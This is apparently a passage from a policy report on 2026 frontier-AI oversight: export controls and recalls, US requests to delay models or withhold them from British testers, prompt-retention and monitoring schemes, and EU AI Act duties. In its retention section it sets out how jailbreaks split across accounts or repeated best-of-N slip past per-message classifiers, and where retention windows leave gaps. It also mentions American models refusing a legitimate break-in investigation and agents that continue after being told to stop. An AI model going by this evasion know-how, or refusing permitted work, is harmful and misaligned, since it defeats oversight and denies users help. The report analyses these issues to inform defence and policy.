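- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

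The total score determines a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. They may raise it, for instance, if the model revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw shortly before that, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak today would be CJS-0 because every security scanner detects the flaw.

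According to Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, other models could do everything that Fable 5 had done. If so, the capability gain was low and possibly zero. The finding that led to two models going offline might then have rated CJS-0 on the scale Anthropic was proposing, which would have supported the company's own defence.

Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is sensible, because blocking something that attackers can already do elsewhere gains little. But it also means that a jailbreak's severity rating falls each time a competitor releases a stronger model, even as more attackers get the ability in question. People can also dispute which tools count as "widely available". And the draft ties the levels to how a developer should respond, so it doesn't cover when a government should intervene, which was the disagreement in June.

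### No published standard and no set appeal

Pre-release testing did not keep Fable 5 on the market. The US government had examined the model's safeguards, received repeated notice of the launch date and, by Anthropic's account, raised no objection. Three days after the launch, it forced the model off the market because of a weakness in those safeguards. Testers in a voluntary arrangement can't certify a model as fit for release, so even a developer that has cooperated fully has no certification to cite if another part of the government later objects.

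The government had not published a standard that Fable 5 had to meet. The June order's secret benchmark did not exist yet, and it was meant to measure a model's hacking ability, not the strength of its safeguards. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a frontier model, because every safeguard in the industry has such gaps.

Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions about this on 18 June (Rep. Sam Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what facts supported the finding of a military-intelligence risk, who had done the technical evaluation, and whether the department had held other models to the same standard, including open-weight ones that remained available. They also asked who could restore access and by what criteria. They requested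 answers by 26 June, the day access was partially restored.

The Export Control Reform Act requires officials to consult other agencies and notify the public before they identify an emerging technology for control. Kessler told the House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, because "is informed" letters don't need the sign-offs that licence applications do. His answer explains how the bureau normally handles such letters, but it doesn't settle whether the department could use the emerging-technology provision without taking the steps the Act requires.

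Anthropic's formal options were poor. It could apply for a licence, but the letter explained only how to apply, not what the company would have to prove. It could also sue, but that would have taken time while its best models earned nothing. Spencer Fane notes that the withdrawal letter provides for no notice, hearing or appeal if the department reimposes the control. Customers lost a product they were paying for and had no part in the process.

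In its statement on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had proposed a similar process in an essay days earlier, with third-party assessment and protection against political favouritism. Loveless's argument for speed is compatible with such a process, because a statute could allow an emergency suspension for a few days and then require officials to show their evidence to a judge or a technical panel.

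Without one, the episode could make developers more or less candid with the government. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that it could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models. Kessler expects the opposite. He told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they don't follow the path in the June order. That order rules out mandatory licensing, but a person familiar with the matter told Axios that the letter to Anthropic had created a "de-facto licensing regime" because no company would now defy the White House.

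## The US requests to limit GPT-5.6 and to keep models from British testers

On 26 June 2026, the day the Commerce Department restored some American institutions' access to Mythos 5, OpenAI agreed to a government request to release its GPT-5.6 models to about 20 partners instead of the public. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them, and Anthropic appears to have done so. Neither request had a published legal basis.

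### GPT-5.6's limited preview

GPT-5.6 is a series of three models: Sol, the most capable; Terra, a cheaper one for businesses; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI's launch announcement said the company had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand, and was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" on social media and said the company had been planning an open one. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. It had agreed because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release.

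Accounts differ on who chose the partners. OpenAI wrote only that their participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean it drew up the list and sent officials a copy. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*, reported that the government had approved each name individually. Under either account, officials had the names by launch day and could have objected to one. The Stack cites a Bloomberg report that the partners used the models through Bedrock, an Amazon cloud service.

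CAISI evaluated the models during the preview. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Cairncross also took part in the process, which OpenAI called a "collaborative back and forth". OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer CAISI's questions, and Altman said the company made "many changes" during the talks. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI released the models to the public the next day, 13 days after the partners got them.

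Constantin's report places the preview under Trump's order of 2 June, but the preview fits the order badly. The framework did not exist until August, and the order does not mention the wait that OpenAI accepted between releasing to trusted partners and releasing to the public. The order's only trigger is hacking ability, but according to Quartz (2026), Sol's abilities in biology and coding also drew officials' attention. OpenAI also held back Terra and Luna, the two lesser models. Quartz concluded that the restricted rollout went beyond the voluntary framework.

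### Who got the next models

Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves who could use their strongest models early, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar programme called Daybreak. In mid-July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which companies got access, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official replied that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. Both statements could be true, because choosing who joins a preview is different from approving a general release.

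Anthropic's next restricted model, Mythos 5.1, went only to "a set of U.S. organizations". The company said it was coordinating with the government to expand access to other partners in the US and abroad. This was close to the arrangement Lutnick imposed for Mythos 5 in late June, although he had since withdrawn the export control behind it.

In September a senior administration official told Politico that having the United States review models first "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If that is literally true, the policy also applied to Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and later to Gemini 4 and Fable 5.2. CAISI's public list of assessments doesn't show whether it did, because the list includes no unreleased American model since 2024.

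### The request about AISI

The official was explaining a request that Politico had reported on 24 September. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, as Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reported.

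This makes some sense, because if a new model can find flaws in American government software, officials will want to patch them before anyone else, including allies, has the model. But AISI tested Fable 5 alongside the US government before the model's June launch, so if the policy was already in force then, it did not keep British testers from that model.

Mythos 5.1 is the only model that Anthropic clearly withheld from AISI, whose director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access. It is less certain whether AISI also missed three models launched on 22 September: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, took Politico's report to mean that the request covered them, but neither company had confirmed this by the time of publication.

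Missing Mythos 5.1 was the more serious loss because AISI had no version of it to test. When AISI misses a pre-release test of a model that is then sold to the public, it can still test the version customers get. It loses the chance to report flaws before launch, and perhaps access to a version with the filters switched off.

The request did less damage than it might have at another time. For part of the time it was in force, AISI could not have run its full set of hacking tests anyway, because of the pause after its July incident.

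On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed course. The reversal restored British testers' access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Reuters, in a report carried by the Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), said that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, repeats the Telegraph's explanation that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied behind the scenes.

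AISI's December findings on a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 suggest that the reversal was real, but it is less clear how long it will last. Two days after the Telegraph's report, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown whether the unpublished American framework bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

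### The argument that this is licensing

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, had already made the full argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the administration now sets the standards that frontier models must meet and decides who gets them early and when the public gets them. In his view, these steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single one created it.

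Conner's argument depends on the export control of 12 June. Anthropic refused a request to withdraw Fable 5, and within hours it had lost the use of two models. Two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed. Conner is certain that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. He concludes that a programme is not really voluntary if the government punishes companies that refuse its requests.

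Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He objects that officials can do it in secret and that nobody can check them. He gives two hypothetical examples. Officials could give the Republican National Committee a new model before an election but deny it to the Democratic National Committee, or they could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor in which the president's family had invested go ahead. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, review by the courts and possibly a congressional power to overturn them.

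The political risk firm Stratfor also used the word "licensing" in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), which warned on 30 June that the restrictions could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals.

Five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, raised the same worry about China on 3 August. Their letter, which Senator Schiff's office (2026) published, went to six senior officials, including Lutnick, Bessent and Cairncross. It calls the government's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable". The senators argue that if customers can't tell whether an American model will stay available, they will plan around the uncertainty, and some will choose Chinese models.

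The senators offer two pieces of evidence. After Anthropic switched off its models, the share price of a Chinese laboratory under American trade restrictions roughly doubled. That reflects investors' expectations and is little evidence of whether any customer switched. Hugging Face also had to use a Chinese model to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models, because American models kept refusing the work. This is stronger evidence, though it concerns developers' own safeguards more than government action. The senators suspect that American laboratories may be overcorrecting because they cannot tell what the government will object to.

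The senators asked nine questions in the letter, most of them about process. They wanted to know what standards the government uses to decide that a model is a security risk, which officials decide, and whether outside experts can take part. They asked how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a flaw the developer can fix, and from an ability that creates an unacceptable risk. They also asked what notice a company gets, whether it can present technical evidence, how long a decision takes, and how it can appeal.

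The seventh question bears most directly on GPT-5.6. It is about the legal authority officials rely on when they tell a developer, "formally or informally", to change a model, particularly when the developer may face an export control if it doesn't comply. It also covers how officials record such instructions under federal records and freedom of information laws. Altman's "many changes" came out of talks of this kind. Without a record, outsiders can't tell which changes the government asked for and which OpenAI would have made anyway.

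The senators asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, or by early September. Conner's article shows that the framework was still secret in mid-October.

### How well the label fits

The administration first answers that the June order rules out licensing, but that disclaimer covers only the order's section on frontier models. The GPT-5.6 preview did not follow the procedure in that section, and the export control rested on a different law.

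Because no licensing rule exists, OpenAI would have broken no published rule if it had launched GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Under a licensing system, launching without a licence would have been illegal, so the government had less legal power than licensing would have given it. OpenAI also had less protection, because a licensing system normally tells applicants what they have to prove and gives them a decision they can challenge, and OpenAI had neither.

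It could also be argued that the companies had their own reasons to agree. Anthropic chose to restrict the first Mythos model in April, so it might well have limited Mythos 5.1 without being asked, though its remark about coordinating with the government suggests that officials had a say in how fast access widened. This argument is harder to make for OpenAI, which had planned an open launch and said publicly that it disliked the alternative. OpenAI may still have judged a two-week delay worthwhile to keep good relations with a government that is also its customer. That would be a commercial reason, but it would stem from the government's power over the company.

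No document shows that officials threatened OpenAI. Conner's argument rests on what happened after Anthropic refused, which is the only clear refusal on record. One example can't show that officials would do the same again, but a company planning a launch that same month would have been foolish to ignore it.

The delays were also short. GPT-5.6 reached the public after 13 days, less than half of the 30 that the June order allows for early access, and Fable 5 was back in under three weeks. So far, this is good evidence against Stratfor's fear of slower innovation. It does less to address the concerns of the senators, who were more worried about uncertainty. A business can plan around a fixed 30-day wait more easily than around one that could last anywhere from zero days to three months.

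"Licensing" is therefore too strong a word for the system as a whole, since officials have no general rule and probably never hear about most models. But Conner's description is close to how a launch worked in the summer of 2026 for the few models with the strongest hacking abilities. The developer showed officials the model, waited, made changes, and released it once the officials were satisfied.

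### What Britain can demand

British ministers had treated AISI's access as fairly secure. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, Narayan told Parliament on 8 July that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, but that AISI was already getting recent frontier models before release. Within eleven weeks, the White House had interrupted that access without a new law or any consultation with the British Parliament.

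In November, the House of Commons' cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). *Guardrails for growth* points out that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. It identifies ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to get access to models, any duty to report incidents, and any power to halt a deployment. The committee called for an international convention and for legislation that includes a duty on developers to prevent harm.

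A power of access would probably not have helped much in September. The committee itself notes that most of the leading models come from American and Chinese companies "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". Britain's most practical option would be to make testing a condition of selling a model there. That condition would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering to British customers. With Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol, the developer would have had to choose between following British law and granting a White House request, and could most easily have avoided the choice by launching later in Britain.

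In a BBC interview on 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release. He said the challenge would come if Britain took a legal step and "lost access to the frontier models" as a result. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) also reports his view that having rules with nobody to regulate is as bad as having all the players and no rules. The Guardian reported that officials worry AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created. Developers may well be more willing to show a flawed model to an institute that cannot fine them.

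The day before Reynolds spoke, Blaise Metreweli, the chief of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had argued for nearly the opposite. She told the Doha Forum that developers should give independent researchers access to advanced models, including open-weight ones, before commercial release, and that this should become as established as safety assessment in aviation and medicine. She also contrasted AISI's budget of £80 million a year with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion, Business Quarter reported. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

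The September request weakens Reynolds' argument, because AISI lost access through a decision made in Washington, at a time when Britain had no such law. But Reynolds is also concerned about British businesses and hospitals that buy these models, and about defenders who need them to repair their own systems. Their access matters more to the country than AISI's head start. He and Byrne disagree about whether developers would give up British sales over a testing rule, and Reynolds has offered no example of a company threatening to do so.

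The government has not been entirely consistent about legal powers. In mid-October it tabled a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Reynolds can support this power and still oppose a duty on every developer to submit every model, because ministers would choose when to inspect. But the power could provoke the same reaction from developers, and it would be hard to enforce against a company with no business in Britain.

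The prime minister, Andy Burnham, prefers an international agreement. Britain holds the presidency of the G20 in 2027, and he wants to use it to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on technical standards, transparency and independent verification. Such an agreement could address the cause of the September problem by committing the United States to let its developers share models with allied testers, which a British statute can't do. It would need Trump's consent, and Butcher notes that Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves. Burnham has kept the option of introducing protections at home before the negotiations end.

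## The thirty-day retention of prompts and outputs at Anthropic

Anthropic acknowledged at the launch of Claude Fable 5 that testing before release could not rule out later jailbreaks. As part of its response, it required every customer of Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to accept 30 days' storage of all prompts and outputs from 9 June 2026, the day both models came out. Many businesses had agreements for zero data retention, under which Anthropic stores no prompts or outputs after it responds. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) told clients that the new rule overrode those agreements for traffic to these models and that customers could not opt out.

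### The terms of storage

The rule applies to what Anthropic calls "covered models", a label unrelated to the NSA's "covered frontier models" under the June order. Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six by late November: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. Businesses can still use other Claude models without having their prompts and outputs stored. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

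Anthropic holds the stored text for customers who buy directly from it, while text from customers who use Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's platform stays in Amazon's or Google's cloud. A business can turn storage on for one workspace and leave it off for the rest, but Anthropic's direct service rejects any request to Fable 5 from a workspace where storage is off.

According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, staff cannot read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, and a tamper-proof log records each access. The policy gives flagging by an automated system as an example of when reviewers can do this, so it may also allow access for other reasons.

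Anthropic automatically deletes prompts and outputs after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them or its systems have flagged them. It can keep flagged conversations for up to two years, according to its *API and data retention*. The exception for flagged conversations also applies to customers with zero retention. The company promises not to train models on stored data without the customer's express permission.

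### What a filter misses in a single message

Fable 5's classifiers check requests as they arrive, so an attack split into harmless-looking pieces can get past them. In the hypothetical example below, a filter scores each request from 0 to 100 for danger and blocks anything above 80.

| Day | Account | Request | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Explain how a certain remote-login product checks passwords | 10 |
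| 4 | B | List what the product's latest security patch changed | 25 |
| 6 | C | Write a program that sends malformed logins to my test server | 55 |
| 9 | D | Make this script run without leaving files on the disk | 60 |
| 12 | E | Compress a folder and upload it in small pieces | 20 |

All five requests get through. Read in order, they look like a plan to break into machines whose owners haven't installed the patch, hide there and steal files. Software can detect the plan if the text of the requests is still stored on day 12. It groups accounts that share a payment card or an internet address, or that name the same product. A second classifier then evaluates each group's requests together. If it flags them, a reviewer checks whether the accounts belong to a security team testing its own system. If they don't, Anthropic can close them. Without storage, the first four requests would be gone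 when the fifth arrived. If a developer kept only the scores, five middling ones from apparently unrelated accounts would be weak evidence of a plan.

Anthropic's own example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt and hopes that one works. Suppose each variation has a 1% chance of success, independent of the others. The chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is

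1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

If an attacker spreads 300 attempts over ten accounts, the 30 on each account could pass for a developer rewording a question, but anyone who sees all 300 together will recognise the attack.

A search for earlier uses of a newly discovered jailbreak can go back only 30 days, so it would miss someone who used the jailbreak six weeks earlier and then stopped. An attacker can also keep Anthropic from holding all their requests at once by spreading them over two months or sending half to another company's model.

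It is less obvious why Anthropic needed to monitor businesses with zero retention, since they are known customers with contracts and are probably less likely to plan a cyberattack than someone who signed up with a throwaway email address. Anthropic's best argument is that their credentials can be stolen. Someone who steals a bank's access key also gets the bank's privacy terms, and Anthropic can't easily spot unusual behaviour if it keeps no record of usual behaviour. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the misuse the company saw in 2026 involved stolen credentials, but does not give the number of cases.

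### Whether a government asked for it

No public evidence shows that any government required or requested this retention. In its statement on the night of the export control, Anthropic described the retention as a policy change with "real costs for us with customers" that let it research and mitigate jailbreaks. The company was defending itself against the government that night, and mentioning a request from officials would have helped its case. Neither the promises it published on 30 June nor Lutnick's conditions for lifting the control include storing prompts. In September Anthropic began exempting some customers, which it could hardly have done on its own if the law had required storage.

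Forrester noted that the 30 days matched the period in Trump's order of 2 June, signed a week earlier, and described safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" as "adjacent concepts". But the order's 30 days are for officials to examine a model before trusted partners get it, while Anthropic's period runs separately for each prompt. Thirty days is also a common retention period in the industry. OpenAI, for example, keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default.

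Based on public information, Anthropic made its own decision to retain prompts and outputs for thirty days. Officials may have privately encouraged this, since the company had spent about ten weeks working with them on the approach behind the order.

### Reporting misuse and handing over text

Storing prompts and outputs makes it easier for Anthropic to keep its promise to report malicious activity to the government, because the stored text helps it find that activity. The promise does not clearly extend to customers' text, because Anthropic could report an attack by describing the technique and its targets without handing over a conversation.

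American investigators who want the text itself would normally need legal process, mainly under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which Congress wrote with email and early computer services in mind. To get the content of messages, they generally need a search warrant, which a judge grants on probable cause. A subpoena is enough for basic account details, such as a name or a means of payment. The Act also restricts what a provider may voluntarily give the government, with exceptions that include life-threatening emergencies and the protection of the provider's own rights or property. The Act's application to conversations with an AI model is less settled than its application to email, but Anthropic's promise to Lutnick does not replace a warrant.

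If served with a warrant, Anthropic usually has no text to hand over under zero retention, but under the June policy it has up to a month of prompts and outputs, and up to two years' worth for flagged conversations.

### Objections from businesses

Microsoft was among the first to react, although it sells access to Fable 5 on its own cloud. On 10 June Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft was limiting employees' use of the model while its lawyers studied the retention terms. The company was worried about customer data and confidential information. TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* adds that Microsoft told staff to use its own alternatives.

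*If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* (Lutkus, 2026) warned people in those professions about putting sensitive documents into the model. A law firm's privileged papers or a drug company's safety reports may be open only to people with particular training or clearance, and Anthropic's reviewers are not among them, however well Anthropic logs access. A bank that lets another company hold its data may also have to notify all its customers and amend their contracts.

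Some businesses could be affected without choosing the model themselves. Forrester pointed out that any software supplier could switch to a Mythos-class model overnight, and advised clients to write retention terms into their contracts with suppliers.

These objections are strong for regulated firms, and Anthropic largely accepted them. They apply less to companies that simply preferred zero retention. Those companies could keep using other Claude models on the old terms.

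### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI offered an alternative first, previewing a system called Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, published on 19 August 2026. OpenAI accepts Anthropic's premise that some serious risks are visible only across several interactions. The system also looks for AI agents that exceed their instructions, for instance by continuing after a user tells them to stop.

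The customer keeps its prompts and answers on infrastructure it controls. OpenAI's automated systems check related interactions together for patterns. When they find one, the customer gets a full alert, and OpenAI gets only its category and severity. OpenAI can use that to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff don't see the text, even after a flag. A customer who thinks the system is wrong can share the conversation in an appeal. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the text encrypted and the customer holds the keys. The exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because the law requires it to report them.

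Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented the two companies as opposites, but OpenAI's detailed terms show a smaller difference. By November OpenAI had reserved the right to deny particular customers zero retention on a model, after written notice. It can then keep their text in encrypted logs that people don't read unless the law requires it. OpenAI can also keep flagged text and have staff read it where the company considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

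### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

In early September, alongside Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, after consulting more than 100 customers about it. Eight members of a risk group for large financial firms helped settle when a person may look at the data and, in the words of the group's president, "who holds the data, who holds the keys" (Help Net Security, *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*).

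Prompts and outputs are still stored, but the customer can keep them in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of this traffic for signs of stolen credentials or of work on cyber or biological weapons. The customer receives any flags, and its staff investigate them. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the cloud provider charges for the storage.

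In late November the 30-day rule was still the default for all six models and Anthropic was introducing the new system in phases, so the headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications. The real-time classifiers still work for these customers, but Anthropic gives up the stored record it called necessary in June. The company evidently thinks the added risk from vetted businesses is tolerable for a few months, which supports the critics who doubted that the rule had to cover everyone.

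### What investigators can no longer see

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with customer storage | Private Safety Processing, with zero retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the text | Anthropic or a cloud provider | The customer, in its cloud account | The customer |
| Who gets the alert | Anthropic | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity |
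| Who can read a flagged conversation | Anthropic's approved reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |

Under either alternative, an investigator at the developer loses access to the conversation. A signal that reads "cyberattack, high severity" doesn't show which software the attacker was after, whether the attack worked, or whether the user was a security engineer doing her job. New jailbreaks also become harder to study, because the developer often needs the exact wording to fix the safeguard. Automated systems could search the stored text again once the developer knows what to look for, but only if the customer still has it. The Stack reports that customers of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards store the data under their own retention policies.

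Attacks spread over several businesses are even harder to detect. If the five accounts in the example belonged to five companies, each company would hold one harmless-looking request. To find the plan, the developer's software would have to compare text across all five companies' storage, and neither announcement says whether it can.

Alerting the customer works well when the customer is the victim, as with a stolen key, but badly when the culprit runs the account. OpenAI at least receives a signal it can act on, whereas Anthropic describes flags that go "directly to the customer". The less Anthropic's staff learn, the less the company can report to the government under its June promise. Officials who want the text would have to get it from the customer, and if the customer is a suspect, serving a warrant would reveal the investigation.

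## The European Union's notification and evaluation rules

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, requires developers of the most capable models to notify the European Commission about them, test them, report serious incidents and keep technical records. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when its AI Office gained the power to demand documents, examine models and fine developers that break the rules. The Act does not require developers to store customers' prompts, though Anthropic chose to store them.

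### Two weeks to notify the Commission

The Act's strictest rules for models apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model is presumed to be in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *Article 52* of the Act gives the developer two weeks to notify the European Commission after the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met".

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a developer commits to a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, starting in May. It must notify the Commission by 15 March, before the model exists. The notice must show that the run will pass the threshold, but it need not include test results or a release date.

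The developer can argue in the notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The burden of proof is on the developer, and if the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. A developer that notifies early has no finished model to test, so it has to argue from forecasts or smaller models. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

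If a developer fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model itself once it finds out. It can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, so it can cover a strong model trained with less compute. The criteria include the model's size, its benchmark results and how many businesses use it. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after a refusal. Article 52 gives no such right to a developer whose model passed the compute threshold and whose arguments the Commission rejected.

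### One model under the Code of Practice

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties in Article 55 of the Act: to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The Act leaves most of the method open, and most leading developers follow a code of practice for the details. The Commission appointed independent experts to draft the code, and Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out its Safety and Security chapter in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. In an accompanying statement, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they call the Code "a voluntary tool" for complying with the Act.

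If the hypothetical developer has signed the Code and gives notice on 15 March, it has four weeks, until 12 April, to settle its safety framework. The framework defines tiers of risk, such as a given level of ability in biology, and describes the safeguards needed at each tier. It also estimates when the developer's models will reach the next tier and names who in the company is responsible. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy. The American order of June 2026 covers only hacking, but the framework has to cover at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

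During training, the developer runs lighter tests at points chosen in advance, for instance after a certain amount of computation. Before release, it carries out a full assessment, in which qualified outside evaluators also test the model. The Code lets the developer skip outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed fully, or if the developer looked for qualified evaluators early and found none. The second exception could matter a lot because good evaluators are scarce, and it gives developers little reason to search hard.

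The developer then decides whether the remaining risks are acceptable, using the criteria in its own framework. Under the Code, it may go ahead only if they are. The AI Office does not take part in this decision, but it receives the reasoning in a model report. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, says the report covers the model's characteristics and how the developer assessed and reduced its risks. The report also includes the outside evaluators' findings.

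The Code requires the AI Office to receive the model report by the time of release, but a developer acting in good faith can send a shorter interim version then and the full report up to 15 business days later. If the hypothetical model goes on sale on 1 October 2027, the full report could arrive on 22 October, three weeks after customers got the model. ALLAI and the law firm BCLP both describe a stricter deadline, with the report due before the model goes on the market. After submitting the report, the developer must update it at least every six months while the model is among the developer's most capable models.

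Suppose that in November the developer learns that its model took part in a serious breach of a hospital's network. The developer has five days to send the AI Office a first report. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and up to 15 days for other harms. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the developer must then send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The time limit for the first report runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, so the five days OpenAI took to realise that its own test had caused the break-in at Hugging Face would not have counted towards it.

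The developer keeps its technical records for at least ten years after release, in this case until October 2037. These records describe the model's architecture, its evaluations and their results, and its safeguards. The developer keeps incident records for at least five years from the date of the incident or the document, whichever is later. The list of records doesn't clearly cover logs of what a model did inside the developer's own systems.

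### Which duties are law, and who signed

The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the legal duties. Some of these, such as technical documentation, apply to every general-purpose model. The Code's specific steps and deadlines apply only to signatories, and some of them resemble duties in California and New York law.

| Matter | Law for every model with systemic risk | Code, for signatories |
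|---|---|---|
| Notice | Within two weeks | Nothing further |
| Managing risk | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Written framework, sent to the AI Office |
| Testing | Evaluate the model, including adversarial tests | Outside evaluators, with two exceptions |
| Documents on a new model | Technical documentation when the AI Office asks | Model report around release |
| Serious incidents | Report without undue delay | First report in 2 to 15 days |
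| Keeping records | 10 years, for developers based outside the EU | 10 years for technical records, at least 5 for incident records |

EU law requires a developer from outside the EU to appoint a representative there, who must keep the model's technical documentation available for ten years after release. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so the rule covers most frontier models.

The list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The list included no major Chinese developer.

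Meta must still comply with the Act despite refusing to sign the Code. It has to prove compliance by other means, and under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, developers in this position may get more requests for information and access. Article 55 gives a "presumption of conformity" only to developers that follow official European standards, although CSET uses that term for the benefit of signing the Code. Signing gives weaker protection, but it is useful because the Commission has accepted the Code as an adequate way to comply. Missing one of the Code's deadlines isn't enough for a fine. The Commission can fine a signatory only if it breaches the Act itself, and would then take its commitments under the Code into account when setting the amount.

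### Powers to inspect, restrict and fine

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) sets out the AI Office's powers under the Act, which come in steps. Under Article 91, the Office can request documents and information. If these aren't enough to determine whether a developer complies, or if the Office needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must provide access, which can include source code. Neither CAISI nor AISI can compel such access.

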